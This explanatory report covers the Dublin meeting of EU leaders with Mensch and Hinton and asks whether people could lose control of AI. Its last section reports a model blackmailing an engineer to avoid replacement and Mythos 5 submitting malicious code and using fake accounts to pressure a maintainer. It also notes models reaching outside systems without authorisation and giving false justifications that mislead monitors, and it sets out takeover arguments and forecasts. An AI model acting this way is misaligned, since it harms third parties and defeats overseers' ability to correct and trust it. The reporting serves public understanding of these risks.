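The retreats in February 2025 and February 2026 each had one theme, but Costa's other informal meetings have often had two. Costa (2025), in *Invitation letter by President António Costa*, gave the Copenhagen meeting of October 2025 a "twofold" focus, on defence readiness and support for Ukraine. Costa (2026), in *Informal meeting of heads of state or government of 23-24 April 2026*, used the same word for the meeting in Cyprus. The Dublin meeting, like those two, was hosted by the country holding the Council presidency, but Costa planned it more like a retreat, with one theme and two guests, until Ukraine was added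 to the agenda.

Draghi and Letta also came with long published reports that governments had been studying for well over a year, so leaders could have their staff check a claim before the meeting and ask about it there. Mensch and Hinton were harder to prepare for, because Mensch had Mistral's policy paper, which is a company's list of requests, and Hinton had interviews, lectures and open letters.

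### Hinton's career

Hinton, who was 78 at the time, spent most of his career on neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI models. *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a National Academies profile by a photographer who visited him in Toronto, recounts that most AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s tried to write intelligence down as rules and logic, and that many thought neural networks were a dead end. Hinton thought large networks could learn from examples instead.

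A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, but it has many layers of them, and when it makes a mistake, it isn't obvious which to change. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards through the layers from the error at the output, calculating how much a small change in each weight would affect the error. Hinton did not invent the method, but a 1986 *Nature* article by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks could use it to learn useful internal representations. Developers still use backpropagation to train models.

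The approach won over most of the field in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Google bought the three researchers' company, and Hinton worked part-time at Google for a decade while keeping his post at the University of Toronto. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

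Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. His departure made his warnings front-page news, partly because few people of his standing had spoken so bluntly, and partly because he no longer worked for a company with a stake in AI.

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Hinton shared with John Hopfield, gave him a title that heads of government recognise. The Brussels Times called him a "Nobel Prize-winning physicist", but he studied experimental psychology and then took a doctorate in AI. His link to physics is the Boltzmann machine, which the prize committee singled out. This network uses equations from statistical physics to learn the typical features of its training data. The committee awarded the prize for discoveries from the 1980s, not for his forecasts about superintelligence.

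### Mensch and his company

Mensch is also a researcher by training. After a doctorate on machine learning for brain imaging, he worked at Google DeepMind in Paris, where he co-wrote a 2022 study of how best to spend a fixed amount of compute, known as Chinchilla after its model. Developers had been making models larger without giving them much more text to learn from. Mensch and his colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, and a model they trained this way beat one four times its size. He could therefore explain to the leaders from experience why compute matters so much.

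Mensch founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two researchers from Meta. The company raised €105 million within weeks, before it had a product. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. That valuation is a poor guide to what Mistral was worth at the time of the Dublin meeting, because it was 14 months old, a long time for an AI company. In March 2026 the company borrowed about $830 million for a data centre near Paris.

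ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker, supplied €1.3 billion of the September 2025 round in return for about 11% of Mistral and a seat on its strategic committee. Some of Mensch's joint appeals were therefore made with a shareholder in his company, including when he and the head of ASML went to see von der Leyen in April 2026.

Mistral's other investors include the French public investment bank Bpifrance and, from the United States, the chipmaker Nvidia and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst. The American investors are awkward for a company that campaigns for European independence, but under the purchasing preference Mistral proposes, an American shareholder without control over strategic decisions would not disqualify it.

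Mensch told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that Mistral's annualised revenue had passed $400 million, about 20 times the figure a year earlier. Annualised revenue is usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company will have taken in less than that over the past year.

Governments are an important part of that business. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement that lets all its services use Mistral's models, and the national employment agency, France Travail, also works with the company. Luxembourg's government has signed a partnership with Mistral. In November 2025, France and Germany announced plans with Mistral and the German software company SAP to bring European AI into their public administrations. So Mensch was speaking to some of his own customers in Dublin. One of them, Macron, had urged people in a television interview in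 February 2025 to download Mistral's chatbot.

### Mensch's commercial interest

The obvious objection to inviting Mensch is that he was advising governments on whether to spend money that his company could receive. The sums could be large for Mistral, whose target of €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 was about one two-thousandth of what European public bodies spend each year. Mistral could also benefit from publicly funded compute, either by using the gigafactories or by supplying computing capacity.

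In Mensch's defence, his commercial interest would have been obvious to everyone in the room, and most people who know what it takes to train a large model in Europe work for companies that do it. AFP described his company, Mistral, as Europe's top developer of AI models. Someone from a smaller European company would have had a similar interest but less experience.

This is a good reason to invite Mensch, but not to make him the only speaker on industry. A hospital director or the head of a manufacturing company could have told the leaders what it would cost to buy a weaker European model for the sake of independence. An economist could have asked whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. Hinton was unlikely to do either, since industrial policy is not his subject. The Commission and national officials could correct for Mensch's bias afterwards, but the leaders would already have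 heard him argue his case persuasively.

### Hinton's expertise

Hinton has no commercial product to promote, though he does promote a cause that has funders. The limits of his expertise are a more serious concern. He knows a great deal about how neural networks learn, which helps him judge whether developers can predict and control what a network will do after training, but is less useful for deciding what a law should require or how governments should enforce it.

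It is also a weak basis for forecasts about jobs, one of the subjects the programme gave him. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Demand for radiologists kept rising. Hinton later told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of scans. He was right that networks would become good at reading scans, but he underestimated how much else radiologists do.

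The leaders have thousands of policy experts at home, but they can't easily get a first-hand judgement from civil servants on whether a strange-sounding danger is real. Hinton is well placed to give one. He also has policy experience, having joined an expert group at the Vatican in September 2025 that issued a declaration on red lines for AI, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025).

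But equally distinguished researchers disagree with Hinton. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has long dismissed warnings that AI will take over. A leader who trusted Hinton because of his prizes would have got a very different answer from LeCun. LeCun would also have been easy to invite, since he is French and started an AI company in Paris after leaving Meta.

### Who else could have come

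American laboratories were absent, although they build most frontier models. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were due at the summit in France that June. The leaders of France, Germany and Italy attend the G7, as do Costa and von der Leyen, but most of the EU's 27 national leaders do not. It made sense to leave these companies out of a discussion about depending on them, but the leaders therefore heard about frontier models from Hinton, who had left Google three and a half years earlier, and Mensch, whose company, by his own account, still had to catch up.

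The most useful addition might have been someone from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI that Bengio chairs. Around 100 experts contribute to it, and about 30 governments and several international bodies, including the EU, nominate people to an advisory panel. It aims to set out where researchers agree and where they don't, which one guest with strong views can't do as well. Hinton was a senior adviser to the first edition, so he could have passed on its findings, and the leaders' staff could read it themselves. Still, a leader unsure what to make of "18 months" would have benefited from hearing how many other experts expect that.

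Specialists in two of Hinton's other subjects would have helped too. A labour economist could have separated the jobs AI can do from the jobs employers will cut, a distinction Hinton missed with radiologists. A cybersecurity official could have described the attacks governments were already facing. The day before the briefing, Carolan (2026) wrote in *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* that cyber threats were escalating across the EU.

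The published guest list also included no one from a consumer group, a trade union or a human rights organisation. Abeba Birhane, who was in the Vatican group with Hinton, runs a laboratory on AI accountability at Trinity College, across the river from the Convention Centre. She is known for examining AI training datasets and the harm their contents can do, and could have spoken about people whom AI systems already treat unfairly. The conversation reportedly covered children's rights and democratic processes, which neither guest specialises in, though elected leaders might answer that representing citizens is their own job.

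English-language coverage seems to contain no public criticism of the choice of Mensch and Hinton. The existing complaints concern the Irish government's AI summit in October. Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, wrote that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had prominent speaking slots at that invitation-only event while Ireland was chairing the final negotiations on simplifying the EU's digital rules. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) wrote to the organising department in April, asking it to include fundamental rights in the programme, but had received no reply by mid-June, according to its *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme* (2026). Costa chose the November guests, so these complaints are not evidence against him, but similar ones would apply to a list with one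 company head and no one from civil society.

On 15 October, a group of European entrepreneurs and scientists also appealed to the 27 national leaders, Costa and von der Leyen in an open letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). They asked for simpler rules, more investment and new institutions for European talent, and warned that anything left out of the 2028–2034 budget would not exist before 2035. A scientist from this group would have had a smaller commercial interest than Mensch, but would have given the leaders much the same message on industry.

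James Green of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, told AFP that Europe should improve the business case for developing AI, strengthen its leverage to secure access to the best foreign models, promote the use of AI across the economy, and limit harm through regulation and international partnerships. Mensch was an obvious guest to discuss developing AI in Europe, and Hinton to discuss its harms, but neither was an obvious choice to explain how to bargain with Washington over access, five months after the American cut-off, or how to get ordinary companies to use AI well.

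## What did the EU leaders do after hearing them?

The leaders made no formal decision on AI in Dublin. They encouraged the Commission to keep working on plans for using AI in industry, and Costa said they would return to the subject in February 2027. In public they talked mostly about money, computing power and customers for European companies, and less about safety. They had already held most of these positions for weeks or months, so it is hard to tell whether the briefing had any effect.

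### What the leaders passed on

The leaders aimed to give the Commission their views on how Europe should adopt AI, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026), a report by the Danish news agency Ritzau. Von der Leyen said afterwards that they supported further work on "visions" for five sectors in which Europe could benefit from AI. Nobody reported anything closer to a decision on AI. Her statement is the only evidence of this support, since the leaders don't seem to have issued a joint text on the subject. The step was modest, because the Commission could have continued this work without asking them.

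Xinhua and EconoTimes reported four other plans.

| Follow-up | Announced by | When | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of the five sector "visions" | Von der Leyen | Around 27 November | Industry |
| Proposal for financing technological sovereignty | Von der Leyen | The "next meeting" | Industry |
| "Tech Creators", a meeting of European technology leaders in Paris | Macron, hosting with the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten | 2 December | Industry |
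| Another leaders' discussion of AI, at Alden Biesen | Costa | 5 February 2027 | AI in general |
| Social Summit with AI's impact on society as a central theme | Costa | 2027 | Jobs and society |

Three of the five concern industry, including the two with the earliest dates. None deals only with the safety of frontier models. EconoTimes, which seems to have used the Council's documents, describes the February discussion as a return to AI in general. Xinhua mentions it directly after Costa's remarks on supervision and international cooperation, so it might come close to a discussion of safety.

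The leaders moved faster on competitiveness earlier in the year. After their retreat at Alden Biesen on 12 February 2026, Costa (2026) said in *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference* that they had "paved the way to agree on concrete actions" in March. Five weeks later they endorsed "One Europe, One Market", a plan with deadlines up to the end of 2027, which Costa (2026) announced in *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference* of 19 March. The next AI discussion is in February, twelve weeks after Dublin, and if that meeting is another informal retreat, it can't adopt conclusions either. Governments had studied Draghi's and Letta's reports for well over a year before they agreed on the competitiveness plan, whereas the leaders had never devoted a discussion to AI before Dublin, so the slower timetable doesn't necessarily mean they care less about AI.

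The six-point "Dublin Declaration" on AI predates the briefing. It came from the Irish government's summit in October, as Kitson (2026) reported at the time in *Dublin declares AI is a good thing*.

### Industry

Von der Leyen said after the meeting that Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment, by the Commission's estimate. Reports differ on what the money would buy. B.T. says it would go on computing power, so that European start-ups can build advanced models. trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), a report by the Austrian news agency APA, adds the development of Europe's own frontier models. Xinhua says the money is for technological sovereignty more broadly. That could include chips, cloud services and ordinary software, which would leave much less for AI itself.

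On any of these readings, €500 billion is an estimate of what Europe needs, and nobody has promised to pay it. Von der Leyen expected the money to come from private investors and the EU's next long-term budget, trend.at reported. The leaders did not say how much would come from each, according to EconoTimes. All 27 governments have to agree on the budget and the European Parliament has to consent, so even the public share was far from settled.

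She also argued that Europe starts from a better position than people think. By her figures, 37% of European companies use AI, and 66% do in Finland, which she called more than double the American rate. She probably meant the Finnish figure, because in August she had said that European businesses were adopting AI "at a similar pace to their American competitors", according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026). She added in Dublin that Europe creates more AI start-ups than the United States, but that many can't get the funding they need.

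Her other example was European manufacturers' high-quality data, which companies could use to build AI tools for their own work. This argument is easier to act on than Mensch's, because a machine-tool maker can adapt an American or Chinese model to its own data. The manufacturer would still depend on a foreign supplier unless it used an open-weight model, but it wouldn't have to wait for Europe to catch up in frontier AI. Von der Leyen seems to want both, and the reports from Dublin don't show which she would fund first if there isn't enough money for both.

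Macron came closest to what Mensch has asked for. He wrote on X that Europe had everything it needed to stay in the race but no time to lose. Trend.at quoted him as saying that companies Europe wants to see grow at home should also get their first big contracts there. Costa had a narrower aim, saying Europe could become "a leading and sovereign player in key areas of the AI value chain", EconoTimes reported. That would still allow Europe to buy some parts of the chain from abroad.

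Ireland may resist a strong preference for European suppliers, since many large American technology companies have their European headquarters there. The title of NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) suggests that the Irish government was siding with those companies by the end of the month. If so, Ireland, which hosted the meeting, disagrees with the meeting's most enthusiastic supporter of buying European about one of Mistral's main requests.

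### Safety and international cooperation

Each guest gave a talk, and Hinton's was part of the discussion of safety, trend.at reported. The leaders' public remarks on safety were general. Martin said Europe was in a strong position to make the regulation needed to deal with AI's risks, according to B.T., and Costa stressed supervision. That day's press reports don't mention any new rule, new institution or money for safety research.

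Neither man said much that was new. EU countries had already said at a meeting in Dublin on 19 September that they wanted to adopt AI quickly and regulate it robustly, according to Jornal Económico's *UE não quer ficar para trás na IA, mas com regulamentação robusta* (2026). The news agency AFP described the EU's position in much the same way in mid-October, in an article published by Digital Journal as *EU takes a page from Ireland's AI playbook* (2026).

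Martin's emphasis may have shifted slightly, but there is little evidence that hearing Hinton changed his mind. In October, Martin had urged critics of AI to focus on the positives and said it would not displace public servants, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). He had also announced a forum on AI's effects at work, so he was already paying attention to the risks. A month later, he made one remark about regulation, after a meeting that covered those risks.

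Costa had called for international cooperation before, in stronger terms than he used in Dublin. In September 2025 he asked the UN Security Council for international rules as ambitious as the EU's AI Act, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. A year later he told the UN General Assembly that the world needed a system for governing AI under the UN, the Cyprus News Agency's *Κόστα* (2026) reported.

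Hinton may also have repeated his idea of linking safety institutes in different countries. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the EU and ten countries had already agreed to launch a network of such institutes. Without passing a law or finding much money, the leaders could have asked this network to take up the problem Hinton raised in Shanghai, but none of them seems to have suggested it in public.

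### Von der Leyen's call for pacing

Two months before Dublin, von der Leyen had sounded closer to Hinton. In her yearly State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September, the Commission president called for pacing the development of frontier models because they could be so disruptive. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

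Her term "pacing" could mean that developers train new models more slowly, or that they train at full speed and hold each model back until it passes safety tests. Euronews' language editions interpreted her differently. The German edition reported that she demanded a brake on frontier models, while the French edition reported that she wanted to "encadrer" them, which means to set rules for them and doesn't imply slowing anything down.

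Slowing the development of frontier models would require the cooperation of the American companies that build most of them, or of the US government. Canada and Britain could help with testing and research, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but neither country can make OpenAI or Anthropic slow down.

Von der Leyen does not appear to have repeated the call in Dublin. B.T., which has the fullest account of her remarks, doesn't mention it, and neither do trend.at and Xinhua. Reporters may have left it out because €500 billion makes an easier headline. But trend.at reports that she wanted some of that money to go into European frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown.

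The two positions are compatible if only the frontrunners slow down. Europe is behind, so it could speed up while the most advanced American laboratories wait for safety research to progress. Mistral would benefit from that arrangement. Washington would probably dislike it, because a request to slow down is less convincing from a competitor that is spending heavily to catch up. Von der Leyen would also have to say what happens once a European model reaches the frontier, since the case for pacing would then apply to it too.

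Her emphasis had changed between speeches before. In late August, according to The National, she called AI "an economic and technological battle" and said Europe now had to scale up. Three weeks later she called for pacing. Her silence on pacing in Dublin is therefore weak evidence that she had dropped the idea, and even weaker evidence that Mensch had persuaded her to.

### From Dublin to early December

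The Apply AI Summit followed in Brussels on 17 November. It is weak evidence of the guests' influence, because it closed a programme of events that had begun a month before the briefing.

Von der Leyen's first sector vision was due around 27 November. On 30 November the Commission received a blueprint for closing the AI gap with the United States and China, according to NewsIreland.EU. Someone presented the blueprint to the Commission, so it was probably advice rather than the vision she had promised. The headline uses the word "launches", but the blueprint was not an EU spending decision.

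Xinhua reported that she would present her financing proposal at the "next meeting", and trend.at gave no date. The next European Council was on 26 and 27 November, but she may have meant a later one.

The European Council looks unlikely to hold a full discussion of AI in December. The leaders have already held the debate that might have taken place on 17 December, and Costa has since said they will return to the subject in February. AI could still come up in December as part of the argument over the long-term budget.

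Costa looked back on the Dublin discussion and spoke about AI again in a speech in Brussels in early December. The Brussels Times' *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns* (2026) reports that he called for investment, secure supply chains and affordable clean energy. He said AI also raised questions about democracy, privacy, security, employment and human dignity, and he wanted a "human-centred approach" that combined innovation with rights, regulation and international cooperation.

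In the same speech, Costa argued that the European Council should concentrate on strategic priorities and the hardest political disagreements instead of trying to decide everything. On that view, it is normal for the leaders to leave the details of AI policy to the Commission. They would still have to settle who pays, because the governments are most likely to disagree about that.

### Did the briefing change anything?

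No leader seems to have credited either guest with changing a policy, and most of the apparent matches between the briefing and EU policy have an earlier explanation. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the Commission opened its call for seven gigafactories on 30 July. The €500 billion figure was newer, but it came from the Commission's estimates, so officials had almost certainly calculated it before Mensch spoke.

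Macron's post is the closest match to anything a guest reportedly said, since Mensch gave almost the same message that day. Macron may have picked it up at the briefing, but he had been promoting Mistral since at least February 2025, and the two have had plenty of other chances to agree on a message.

The Paris meeting on 2 December suggests that European companies have influence through other channels. Its name, "Tech Creators", recalls the chief executives' opinion piece from May. If Macron and Jetten took the name from there, the companies' message had reached them months before Dublin. Mensch's briefing would then have been part of a long campaign, and it would be nearly impossible to separate its effect from the rest.

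Hinton's influence is even harder to detect. No leader is reported to have repeated his 18-month figure or spoken of losing control of AI. Most of the harms Costa listed in December could happen without AI escaping human control, although "security" could include loss of control too. Employment was one of Hinton's assigned subjects, and Costa has made it a theme of the Social Summit. But Costa said the leaders had discussed technology's effects on the labour market during the past year, so they didn't need Hinton to raise it.

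The war in Ukraine probably made it harder for both men to make an impression. *Informeller EU-Gipfel in Dublin* (Bonse, 2026) says the war overshadowed the meeting, and trend.at wrote that Costa had "originally" made AI the main topic.

Three weeks is also a short time to look for an effect. If Hinton persuaded anyone, the financing proposal could include money for safety research, or there could be a separate session in February on controlling advanced AI. A firm rule on buying European would suggest that Mensch had an influence, though the same doubt about who persuaded whom would apply.

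A better account of what the leaders made of their two guests may also appear. Costa gave his December speech at an event marking the handover of EuroComment, a briefing service, from Peter Ludlow, who had covered European Council meetings for 26 years, to Jim Cloos. If Cloos decides to write about Dublin, he could get that account from the participants.

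## Could people lose control of AI as soon as Hinton warned?

AI could surpass people by May 2028, the end of Hinton's 18 months, but the evidence doesn't show that this is likely. AI is already speeding up AI research, yet people who follow that research closely still disagree by more than a decade about when AI will surpass people. Being surpassed wouldn't by itself mean losing control. Hinton argues that it would lead to that, and several tests in 2026 support parts of his argument.

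### Hinton's argument

Hinton also warns about misuse by bad actors and mass unemployment, but he treats an AI takeover as a separate risk. He told Goldberg (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, that AI might take over "because it's a better form of intelligence". In lectures since 2023, he has explained that this advantage comes mainly from being digital.

Two computers can run the same model. If each copy learns from different text, its weights change differently, and the copies can average those changes so that both benefit from all the text. Developers train large models this way on thousands of chips. People can't share knowledge this way because no two brains are wired alike and the connection strengths in one would be useless in another, so they have to put what they know into words.

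Hinton usually estimates that a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits of information. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits, so copies that share all their weights once pass on as many bits as 160 billion sentences. Speakers convey roughly 39 bits a second on average, according to a 2019 comparison of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. At that rate, reading out 16 trillion bits would take about 13,000 years, while a fast data-centre connection that carries 400 billion bits a second could send them in 40 seconds.

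The comparison exaggerates the advantage, because most of the bits in an exchange of weights carry nothing new. But even if only one bit in a million mattered, the exchange would carry as much information as 160,000 sentences, about as many as in two dozen novels. More importantly, copies pool what they learn mostly during training. Once a company puts a model to work, its weights usually stay fixed, so a million copies talking to customers don't automatically learn from each other. The company has to collect the results and train a new version.

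Sharing weights might let AI come to know more than any person, but Hinton's explanation of how people could lose control of it concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own. An agent has to set itself sub-goals, just as someone who wants to get to Europe first has to get to an airport. Staying switched on and gaining control are sub-goals that help with almost any task, because an agent can't finish its work if someone switches it off, and it can usually do more if it controls more. Hinton therefore expects capable agents to pursue both, even if nobody asked them to and they have no fear of death.

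Some evidence for this predates 2026. In a test that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails suggesting that another model would soon replace it. The emails also revealed that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair to stop the replacement. The result shows that a model can act this way under pressure, but it doesn't show that a model often would, because Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options.

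Hinton argues that keeping a person at the off switch would not be a reliable safeguard, because a system much better than people at persuasion would only have to convince that person not to use it. He has pointed out that a politician can get a crowd to storm a building without going there. Current models are persuasive but far from irresistible. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that a short conversation with a chatbot lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average. That is a large effect for one conversation, but most of the participants' belief remained. Persuading a trained operator to break a safety rule is also harder than using good evidence to talk someone out of a false belief.

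Hinton's remark in Toronto that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones is true of animals, but less so of people. Prime ministers give orders to scientists who are cleverer than they are, and shareholders control companies full of experts. They can do this because laws, contracts and people's need for a salary give them power that doesn't depend on intelligence. Hinton would probably answer that the difference in intelligence between a minister and a scientist is tiny. Field reported him as saying that the difference between people and AI could be much greater than in his comparison with the five-year-old.

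None of these steps is certain or has a set date. In December 2024 Hinton told the BBC that he saw a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. He has since shortened his timetable, but he is still describing what could happen.

### AI that cares for people

Hinton's one good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. A mother can't easily ignore her baby's crying, because evolution has given her instincts to care about the baby's welfare. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. An AI that really cared about people would not want to stop caring, just as few mothers would take a pill to stop loving their children.

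He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically. According to Field, Hinton and Christiano both regard reinforcement learning from human feedback as a "temporary band-aid". It could teach a model to sound caring, just as it teaches a model to sound polite. The remedy therefore depends on solving the problem that worries Hinton, which is how to give a model particular aims and check that it has them.

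A mother looks after her baby but doesn't take its instructions. If AI cared for people in the same way and they could no longer correct it or shut it down, they would have lost control by the usual definition, even if life was pleasant. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, objected to the comparison and said AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. Hinton seems to have given up on full control and to be looking for a way to live without it. In January 2026 he gave a lecture, announced in Queen's University's *Living with Alien Beings*, on how people can coexist with superintelligent AI.

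### AI systems acting against instructions in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the best-known case during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Its researchers asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

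In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm but calls it serious. The researchers had deliberately left internet access on, as they normally did in such tests at the time, and had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on the models it releases to the public.

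In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the model in a simulation of the incident to check whether it had simply thought that everything was part of the test, in which case the incident could be dismissed. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. These findings make an honest mistake a less convincing explanation. The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

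Anthropic had already found four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. This makes their actions easier to excuse than those of Mythos 5. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of tests and training for similar cases. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no further cases as severe.

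Four cases in 481 million transcripts is not very reassuring, because in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to do anything of the kind. The 9 out of 43 in AISI's test is the more useful rate for a capable model with a hard task, internet access and no hacking safeguards. Anthropic also found one of its four cases only in August, although it had happened in January. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it.

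These incidents support Hinton's points about sub-goals and persuasion. Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive a stranger, but it tried to because that helped with the task. The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will try to stay switched on or gain power for its own use. The models were pursuing goals their testers had given them, though by means the testers had not allowed, and there are no reports that any resisted being shut down. People found out what had happened and changed how they run the tests. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

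How long people can keep doing this depends on how long they can recognise what a model is doing. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, because a person or program reading a model's reasoning may accept a false explanation. The problem would be more serious with a model that made up more convincing explanations.

### What forecasters expect, and when

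Forecasts about AI are hard to compare because they are often about different events. Hinton spoke of AI surpassing people. Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke in Toronto mainly about an AI takeover, and a week later discussed superintelligence in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher and co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, expects AI to develop much more slowly. He gave his estimates on 27 November in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the commentator Benjamin Todd, who extended a trend in Anthropic's data on its own research.

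| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI surpasses people | Might happen within 18 months, by May 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, if developers don't slow down |
| Christiano | AI takeover | About 10% within a year |
| Christiano | AI takeover | About even within three years, if development continues at full speed |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Company goal for March 2028 |
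| Todd | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausible by the end of 2027 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, as the result of an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median estimate of 2040 |

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, the improved AI does so faster, and progress becomes too fast for the people who started it to control. Erdil considers this less likely than Hinton does and doubts it will happen soon, but he still gives it about one chance in five before 2029. That year begins only seven months after Hinton's 18 months end.

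Christiano's estimates of takeover risk, 10% for the next year and 50% over three years, are consistent. A steady risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, and it would take about 21% a year to reach 50%. But the 50% estimate assumes that companies go as fast as they can, and he told Patel that the risk for the next year would then be well above 10%. He also thinks much of the risk comes later in the three years.

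Christiano, as quoted by Wells, uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals are in charge on Earth, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the American military. He thinks many people would probably die. This would be a much greater loss of control than in AISI's test or any other test so far.

He gave more of his reasons in the second lecture, on 10 November, which the Canadian news site BetaKit covered in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He said there was no real evidence that progress would slow within four years. In October, AI had produced a surge of new mathematics that he thought outdid the previous decade, and he called this an alarming warning shot. The same could happen in machine learning, which resembles mathematics in many ways. He acknowledged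 that machine learning is messier and more limited by a shortage of compute, but the leading companies are also investing far more in automating it.

Christiano said in the same lecture that there was "material risk even within the next six to 18 months". Hinton gave his own 18-month figure in Toronto the next day, 11 November. The matching numbers may be a coincidence, because Christiano was talking about the risk of a takeover.

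According to Patel, Christiano believes that none of the current approaches to controlling superintelligence has a better than even chance of working. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which could take six to twelve months. Otherwise, a company that slowed down for safety might lose its methods to a rival that didn't. He admitted that few people share this view, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

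### AI that speeds up AI research

The most important evidence for a short timetable came out on 5 November, eight days before the Dublin meeting. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR looked at internal results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

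If that pace holds, 18 months of progress will equal three years at the old rate. Mythos 5 came a little over three years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023. GPT-4 could write short pieces of code, while Mythos 5 could try to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code to win a test. Another advance of that size by May 2028 might well produce AI that is better than most people at most mental work, which is one possible meaning of Hinton's forecast.

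But the doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. At that rate, 18 months would bring about as much progress as 25 months at the old pace. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

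Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says much of the missing evidence could be read in several ways. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust the judgement of a careful group that saw the data. Some readers had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

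Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve because companies use more compute and because researchers find better methods. The supply of compute was not growing faster than before, so better methods had to provide all of the extra speed. Cotra estimates that researchers had to find them about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

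Finding a better method takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which one can write as

speed of research = √(labour × compute for experiments)

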